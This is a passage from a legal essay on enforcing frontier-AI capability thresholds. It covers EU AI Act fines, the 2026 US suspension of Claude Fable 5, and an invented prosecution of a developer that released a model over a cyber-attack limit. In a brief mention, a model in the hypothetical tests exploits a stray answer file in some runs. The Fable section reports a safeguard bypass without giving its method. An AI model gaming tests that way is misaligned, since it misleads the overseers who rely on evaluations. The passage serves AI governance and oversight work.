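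A provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules, refused access or ignored such a request could face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission would have to prove the infringement. A fine that large would very probably count as criminal under *Engel*, but the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase it. The fine in *Menarini* was upheld because it was open to roughly this kind of review.

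A recall might cost the provider far more than a fine, but the EU courts would probably review it less closely. They have traditionally given the Commission some latitude on complicated technical questions, and the AI Act gives them unlimited jurisdiction only over fines.

The Commission has had little time to use these powers. Providers have had to notify it of models above the compute threshold since August 2025, but it could not fine them until 2 August 2026. It doesn't appear to have announced a contested designation, an expert evaluation or a fine since then, and the scientific panel doesn't appear to have issued a public alert. The compute presumption is therefore the only part of the scheme that has had much effect so far.

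### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government order that relied on no published threshold led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable models then available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter received on 12 June ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

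Commerce used an "is informed" letter, an export-control power that lets it privately tell a company that certain exports now require a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often used such letters to stop semiconductor sales to particular Chinese companies, but had never issued one this broad. It was also unclear whether the law covered the models. After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that one of the rules cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a limited group of countries, although the order covered every foreign national. Someone who types a question into Fable never receives the model's files, so it is doubtful that answering the question counts as exporting the model.

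The government and Anthropic disagreed about what the model had done. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's version from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. By his account, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could bypass Fable's safeguards in a way that Sacks linked to the working of a cyber weapon. The administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

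An outside certifier could have settled part of this within days. It could have used the bypass that worried the government to test Fable on 50 pieces of software, then given the same tasks to GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model that Anthropic named as equally capable. If both models found the same flaws, Anthropic would have been right that Fable added little. If Fable also turned some of the flaws into working attacks and GPT-5.5 could not, the government's concern would have looked much more reasonable.

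But even an excellent test could not have shown that Fable was over the limit, because the government never published a rule about how much help a model could give, once its safeguards were bypassed, before it had to come off the market. Anthropic argued that nobody can make safeguards impossible to bypass, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release. The two sides could therefore have accepted every test result and still disagreed about the suspension.

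The government could act without first proving its case to a judge, and Anthropic then had to persuade the department to reverse its decision. Anthropic's options in court were also limited, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, although a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind an order to give up its American wind farms. Anthropic might have made a similar argument, but it chose to comply and negotiate. Under export-control law, an individual who wilfully disobeyed the letter could have faced up to 20 years in prison.

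Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that the restrictions ended after Anthropic promised, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, according to Bove (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that administers export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

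It is unclear from these statements whether the model had become safer, its safeguards had improved or officials had decided that they had overreacted. Another developer could not use them to work out what to fix before releasing its own model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile, and LawAI describes the order as a "de facto licensing regime". It differed from ordinary licensing, in which applicants know what they have to show.

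The US House of Representatives bill would make the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, though they might avoid this limit by citing a different reason, such as export control. Fable was unavailable for only 19 days, so a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could have covered the whole period without an ordinary court review. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to show a judge that the bypass created an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Evidence of a working cyber weapon might have met that standard, but a demonstration that found a few minor flaws would not have.

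## A prosecution worked through from test to verdict

An emergency order can take a model off the market within days, but prosecutors who want a prison sentence need evidence that will still convince a jury a year or more later. The hypothetical case below shows how they collect it. It uses the statute from the running example, which sets a limit of 50 per cent under a published protocol.

Larkfield is an imaginary American AI company. On 2 May, its head of testing emails the chief executive that a new model completed the attack in 64 of 100 runs under the protocol. A rival is about to launch, and on 4 May the chief executive releases the model anyway. On 1 June, Larkfield replaces this May version with an updated June version. On 10 June, a certifier working for the licensing regulator signs a threshold certificate reporting that the June version succeeded in 14 of 20 runs. The regulator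 passes the certificate to federal prosecutors, who are interested in the release of the May version.

| Step | Who decides | Standard | Permitted use of the 10 June certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | Investigators | Reasonable grounds for an inquiry | Starts the inquiry |
| Preservation letter | Prosecutors | None | Identifies the files to keep |
| Subpoena for company records | Grand jury, guided by the prosecutors | A reasonable possibility that the records are relevant | Shows why they are relevant |
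| Search warrant for the model | Magistrate judge | Probable cause | Supports the agent's sworn statement |
| Confirmatory test | Two testing teams | The published protocol | None; the second team should not see it |
| Charge | Prosecutors, then the grand jury | Evidence that will probably convict; then probable cause | Grand jurors may read it without hearing from the certifier |
| Pretrial hearing | Trial judge | More likely than not | The judge may read it when deciding what jurors can hear |
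| Trial | Trial judge, on whether the case can go to the jury | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to convict | None here, because it concerns the June version |
| Instruction and verdict | The judge instructs and 12 jurors decide | Beyond reasonable doubt | None here, for the same reason |

### Securing the model

The first alert in a capability case will probably come from a certifier or an employee. Under the US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the police within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model or loss of control over it could qualify, but a high test score would not. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

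On 12 June, prosecutors write to Larkfield and its cloud host, asking them to keep every version of the model, the test records and the server logs. Anyone who has read the letter could still delete files, but they couldn't claim not to know about the investigation, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison.

An agent then asks a magistrate judge for a search warrant. The certifier has found that the model used a stray answer file in 3 of its 14 successful runs, and the agent should disclose this. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can get evidence thrown out if the agent knowingly or recklessly made false statements to obtain the warrant and an honest statement would not have shown probable cause. Most courts treat serious omissions the same way. With the three runs counted as failures, the model still succeeded in 11 of 20, which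 is probably enough for a warrant. The agent also has to explain why a test of the June version suggests that the May files will contain evidence, which is easy if the update changed little.

The warrant needs to cover the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the software that runs the model, its hidden instructions, settings and tools, and the filters on its inputs and outputs, because the testers need all of these. Prosecutors shouldn't count on Larkfield to rebuild them later. In 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, the FBI found another way in, and no appeal court decided whether the order was lawful.

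A technician copies all of this and records a hash of every file in a signed inventory. One sealed copy goes to a custodian the judge has approved, and the testers work from duplicates. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. That makes the evidence cheap to store but also easy to steal, and a thief could use it to attack networks. The custodian should encrypt it, keep it offline and record everyone who opens it.

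A technician who copies digital evidence may not have to testify in court. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) explains two federal evidence rules that took effect in December 2017. In one of its examples, a technician in San Diego copies a robbery suspect's phone and checks the copy with a hash, and a colleague in Atlanta examines it. If the defence doesn't dispute the copying in time, the technician's written certification is enough to authenticate the copy, and only the colleague testifies. This doesn't breach the right to confront witnesses, because the certification only shows that the copy is genuine. It can't replace testimony about what an AI model can do.

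### Proving that the tested version was the deployed one

The best proof is a record, made on 4 May, of the hashes of the files the servers loaded. If these match the hashes of the sealed files, the testers have the right version. A log kept by the cloud host is better than one kept by Larkfield, because Larkfield could not have edited the host's log.

Such a log usually shows which account released the model, but not who was using the account. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* describes a similar problem in *United States v. Browne* (2016). Facebook could confirm that certain accounts had exchanged messages, but prosecutors needed other evidence that the defendant was using the name "Billy Button". Here, the other evidence is the chief executive's written approval of the release.

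Suppose the logs are missing and Larkfield claims that the public received a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The copy's hash would differ from the original's, and its abilities might too. The model's saved answers may not show which version the public received. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to tell four models' answers from those of their quantised copies, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. A mismatch between the saved answers and the original model's answers to the same prompts wouldn't prove that Larkfield had served a different model either. The researchers compared commercial services with their own copies of the same models, and the answers never matched exactly in 100 queries, even with random sampling turned off.

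Two newer methods may do better. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the edge of a model's knowledge, and it detected all 155 substitutions in its main test with no false alarms in 16 controls. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent. The method also needs a live service to query, and the May version is no longer live. The method in *API-TAIL* (2026) needs only the model's weights and the text a service returned, so investigators could perhaps apply it to answers that customers saved in May. But the paper warns that an auditor who compares a service with only one reference set-up may mistake a legitimate difference in how the provider runs the model for a substitution. I would use either method to support a server log, not to replace it.

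Special hardware could make this proof much stronger. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran tests inside a sealed area of a processor, which signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result. It can later sign each answer too, to show that it came from the tested model. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court after an accident.

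Their prototype handled only a small, heavily quantised model and needed about 22 times the resources of ordinary processing. That model scored 51 per cent on a general-knowledge test, against 59 per cent for a fuller version. Other settings explain some of the difference, but a legal limit of 55 per cent would have caught only the fuller version. Cai and colleagues found much less overhead on one suitable graphics chip, where a model lost under 3 per cent of its throughput when handling 64 requests at once. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) still describes running large models entirely inside such hardware as impractical. For now, prosecutors will mostly depend on logs and sealed copies.

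### When the model changed after the release

The testers run the sealed May version, using the protocol in force on 4 May and tools that existed then, because the June certificate can't show what the May version could do.

Suppose the May version succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and the June version in 70. Larkfield then crossed the limit on 1 June, and prosecutors should bring charges only over that release, if they can show that somebody knew what the June version could do. With 16 saved versions, of which only the last is known to be over the limit, testers could start with the eighth and halve the range each time. They would find the first version over the limit in four rounds, if the score never fell from one version to the next. Updates sometimes make a model worse at particular tasks, so the testers should also check the neighbouring versions.

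If Larkfield has deleted the May version, an expert could compare the training records and argue that the update was too small to have created the ability. That argument may be convincing if the update only changed the model's tone, but not if it added a month of training on computer code. Jurors may hold the deletion against Larkfield if it was meant to hide evidence, but not if it followed a routine schedule.

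A legislature can prevent much of this trouble by making developers keep every model version they deploy. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers and their assessors to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. That matches the usual time limit for federal prosecutions, but "supporting materials" may not include the model.

The choice of offence matters here too. Prosecutors could cite a quick June update as evidence that the harmless May version was already illegal under the "can easily be modified" wording in the September summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office.

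### What the company and its staff must hand over

The email of 2 May is the best evidence of what the chief executive knew, and Larkfield has to produce it because the Fifth Amendment right not to testify against oneself does not extend to companies. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a grand jury demanded the records of two companies from their president, Randy Braswell, who argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that he had to comply because he held the records on the companies' behalf.

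Larkfield's chief executive therefore can't withhold the email just because it may convict her. Prosecutors may tell the jury that Larkfield handed it over, but not that she personally did. Jurors may still infer from her senior position that she knew what it said. Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in his dissent that the majority was taking away a personal right because of where someone worked. The rule also applies to firms that are not corporations. A brief by the Department of Justice (2019) defends a ruling that applied it to limited liability companies.

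Nobody can make the chief executive explain the email, to investigators or at trial, and prosecutors may not ask jurors to hold her silence at trial against her. The head of testing may also refuse to answer if his answers could incriminate him, but prosecutors can get a court order that gives him immunity and makes him testify. If they later charged him, they would have to show that none of their evidence came from that testimony, a burden the U.S. Supreme Court called "heavy", so they should decide early whether to treat him as a witness or a suspect.

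A subpoena covers only records that already exist. It can't make Larkfield run new tests, which is another reason to obtain the model itself.

Companies have more protection against self-incrimination in Europe. English law extends the privilege to them, although Parliament often removes it by statute. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that competition officials may demand a company's documents but may not make the company admit to breaking the rules.

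### When a regulatory test becomes a criminal search

The certifier did not need a warrant to test the June version, because Larkfield had to allow the test as a condition of its licence. Regulators may share evidence of crime that they find during a genuine inspection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a vehicle dismantler's yard under a licensing law and found stolen cars. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search, even though the inspection law and the criminal law were aimed at the same problem.

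Prosecutors shouldn't then send the certifier back to collect the rest of their evidence. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Court allowed officials to look for the cause of a furniture shop fire that night and the next morning without a warrant. But it excluded what they found on later visits, and held that officials who want more evidence for an arson prosecution need a criminal warrant. In the Larkfield case, the need for a criminal warrant begins on 10 June, or at the latest when the regulator refers the certificate.

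A testing programme is harder to defend legally if it exists to supply evidence to prosecutors. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital in South Carolina had worked with police to test pregnant patients for cocaine and report positive results. The US Supreme Court held that these tests were unreasonable searches if the women had not consented. The comparison isn't exact, because a licensed company can expect much less privacy than a patient. But a regulator would be wise to have safety reasons for each test and to decide case by case whether to refer the result to prosecutors.

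The FRONTIER Act would let the Attorney General obtain an IVO's unredacted assessment and supporting materials on request. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, check corrective action or monitor a change in risk. Those purposes do not include building a criminal case, so if a prosecutor quietly asked for an extra assessment, the defense would likely move to exclude the results.

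Canadian law draws this line more clearly. *R v Jarvis* (2002) held that tax officials must stop using their audit powers once their main purpose is to establish criminal liability. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that prosecutors had wrongly used answers that government inspectors had forced from Ernest Saunders, the former head of Guinness. The court did not object to using material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents or breath samples. A model's files should count as such material, but an engineer's forced account of how to elicit the attack would not.

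### The confirmatory test and the charge

In July, the certifier runs the sealed May version of the model 100 times on a practice network without the stray file, and it succeeds in 70 runs. A second team, which hasn't seen either of the certifier's results, records 66 successes in its own 100 runs. Both results are over the limit, even after allowing for chance. Each team keeps its full records for the defence.

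The prosecutors now decide whether to charge. Under Justice Department policy, they should do so only if they expect the admissible evidence to be enough for a conviction. The capability evidence is strong, so knowledge is the main question. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* shows how hard it has been to convict people over risky products. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a fire in one of its Pintos killed three people. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but not the company. But a jury did convict Marjorie Knoller of homicide when her dogs killed a neighbour in San Francisco after about 30 earlier incidents and many warnings.

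Those cases concerned deaths, while Larkfield's offence is the release itself. But the email makes the chief executive look more like Knoller than like Ford's managers. Two days before the release, it gave her a score of 64 out of 100 on the test named in the statute, which is much more specific than a warning that AI is dangerous. Without the email, I doubt prosecutors should charge her. A senior Justice Department official said in a 2025 speech about digital assets that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime".

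The prosecutors take the case to a grand jury, which charges both Larkfield and the chief executive.

### Hearing, trial and verdict

At the pretrial hearing, the judge finds the July tests reliable enough for the jury to hear. She excludes the June certificate, which started the case, because it concerns a different version and jurors might give its official wording too much weight. It is also no evidence that anyone had been warned, because the certifier signed it five weeks after the release.

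At trial, the engineers who supervised the July tests describe their runs, and the defence questions them. A cloud engineer explains the log showing that the sealed files match the ones Larkfield deployed. The head of testing, who has immunity, says that he sent the email, and company records show that the chief executive replied to it. The defence's own retest produces 63 successes in 100, so her lawyers concentrate on what she knew. They suggest that she thought the email was about an experimental version that Larkfield never meant to sell.

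Once the prosecution has finished, the defence asks the judge to acquit. She refuses, because a reasonable jury could convict on this evidence. At the end she tells the jurors:

> "The experts have told you how often the model succeeded in their tests. You decide how much weight to give their evidence. You may convict a defendant only if the prosecution has proved beyond reasonable doubt that the version released on 4 May could complete the attack in at least half of attempts under the protocol, and that the defendant knew this at the time."

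The jury should convict both defendants if it rejects the chief executive's explanation that she misread the email. She replied to it, "Understood, we launch Monday anyway", which makes the explanation hard to believe. A company is normally guilty if an employee commits the crime in the course of her job and at least partly for its benefit, so her conviction would normally lead to Larkfield's. If the jurors think she may honestly have misread the email, they must acquit her. They could still convict Larkfield if the head of testing knew what the model could do and helped to release it.

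### If the result is close to the limit

Suppose the July tests had instead produced 55 successes in 100. The true rate could easily be below 50 per cent, so prosecutors should not charge anyone yet. They have the model and can pay for more runs. If 1,000 runs gave 550 successes, luck would no longer be a likely explanation for a result above 50 per cent.

With such a narrow margin, though, other doubts matter more than chance. If a fair-minded expert could reject one success in ten because of how the model achieved it, the rate would fall from 55 per cent to 49.5. More runs would not remove that doubt. Prosecutors should not bring a charge unless the scoring is beyond serious argument. If they do, the judge should acquit once they have presented their evidence. The regulator needs less proof, so it may still be able to restrict the model.

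### If two qualified certifiers disagree

Suppose the certifier gets 70 successes in 100 runs and the second team gets 41 in 100. Luck alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 pairs of tests, so the teams must have done something differently. Combining the results into 111 successes in 200 would be a mistake because that figure describes neither test.

The teams should compare their logs and settings before anyone files a charge. If the second team forgot to switch on a tool that the protocol requires, it should repeat its test. If it then gets 68, the disagreement is over and the prosecution can go ahead.

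But both teams may have followed the protocol. It might allow "adequate" computing time, which one team took to mean two hours per run and the other eight. In that case, developers cannot tell from the statute which version of the test determines whether a model exceeds the threshold. Courts generally resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and the judge should do so here. The regulator can clarify the protocol for future models.

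If nobody can explain the gap, prosecutors should drop the case. American law would probably let a jury believe the first expert and convict, and an appeals court would seldom overturn the verdict. I think convicting would be wrong unless the jurors had good reason to reject the second expert's work. Two competent teams have tested the same files and reached opposite answers, which leaves reasonable doubt.

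### If the developer relied on a negative certificate

Now suppose there was no email. In April, Larkfield gave the May version to a licensed certifier, which reported 31 successes in 100 runs and certified that the model did not meet the threshold. The chief executive read the report and released the model. In July, other testers discovered that one of the certifier's tools had not been working, and they recorded 70 successes.

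The chief executive should be acquitted, because she did not know that the model had the forbidden capability. She doesn't need a special defence or have to prove her good faith, because the prosecution has to prove that she knew, and the certificate is powerful evidence that she did not. She would probably also escape a charge of recklessness, since she had asked a competent outsider and had no reason to doubt the answer.

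The certificate protects her only as far as her reliance was honest. It would help her very little if:

- Larkfield had given the certifier a weaker version than the one it released;
- her own staff had told her about much higher scores;
- she had hired three certifiers and kept quiet about the two that found a crossing.

If the statute covers keeping a model in service, her protection also ends once she learns of the July result.

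She might also argue that the government had misled her. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company charged with polluting a river could try to show that official regulations had led it to think its conduct was lawful. It is unclear whether a private certifier with a government licence counts as an official. Courts have disagreed about whether licensed gun dealers do. In *United States v. Tallmadge* (1987), the Ninth Circuit overturned a man's conviction because a licensed dealer had told him he could legally buy guns, but other appeals courts have refused to treat dealers as officials. The defence also mainly concerns mistakes about the law, while the April certificate was wrong about a fact.

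Officials' silence can also help the defence. Just Security recounts the case against FedEx for shipping drugs from illegal online pharmacies. The judge had asked to hear from two federal drug agents who had dealt regularly with the company and never told it to stop. Prosecutors dropped the charges four days into the trial without explaining why. A prosecution would be similarly awkward if a regulator had received Larkfield's negative certificate and raised no objection.

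### A model clause

A legislature could write most of these rules into the offence. The clause below, like the case, is invented.

A threshold certificate is evidence of what happened in the test it describes, but it does not create a presumption that a model had the prohibited capability. The prosecution may use a certificate at trial to prove capability only if someone who supervised the test testifies, and the defence has had the complete test record and a fair opportunity to repeat the test. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the version the defendant deployed had the prohibited capability on the date charged, and that the defendant knew it. A defendant may use a certificate that a model did not meet the threshold to show what they believed.

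| Phrase | What it does |
|---|---|
| "evidence of what happened in the test" | Lets jurors hear that the model succeeded in 70 of 100 runs, but leaves them to decide what that proves |
| "does not create a presumption" | Stops a judge telling jurors that they must accept the certifier's conclusion |
| "at trial to prove capability" | Leaves investigators free to use the certificate for a warrant, and prosecutors free to show that it had warned the defendant |
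| "a person who supervised the test" | Rules out a director who only signed the result |
| "the complete test record" | Includes failed runs, abandoned runs and the stray answer file |
| "a fair opportunity to repeat the test" | Gives the defence the sealed model, the tools and enough computing time, at public expense if necessary |
| "the version the defendant deployed" | Prevents a test of the June version from standing in for the May version |
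| "on the date charged" | Excludes abilities that only later updates or tools made possible |
| "the defendant knew it" | Protects a developer who honestly relied on a mistaken test |
| "to show what the defendant believed" | Lets the defence use a negative certificate for this purpose without calling the certifier, since the question is what the defendant read and not whether it was right |
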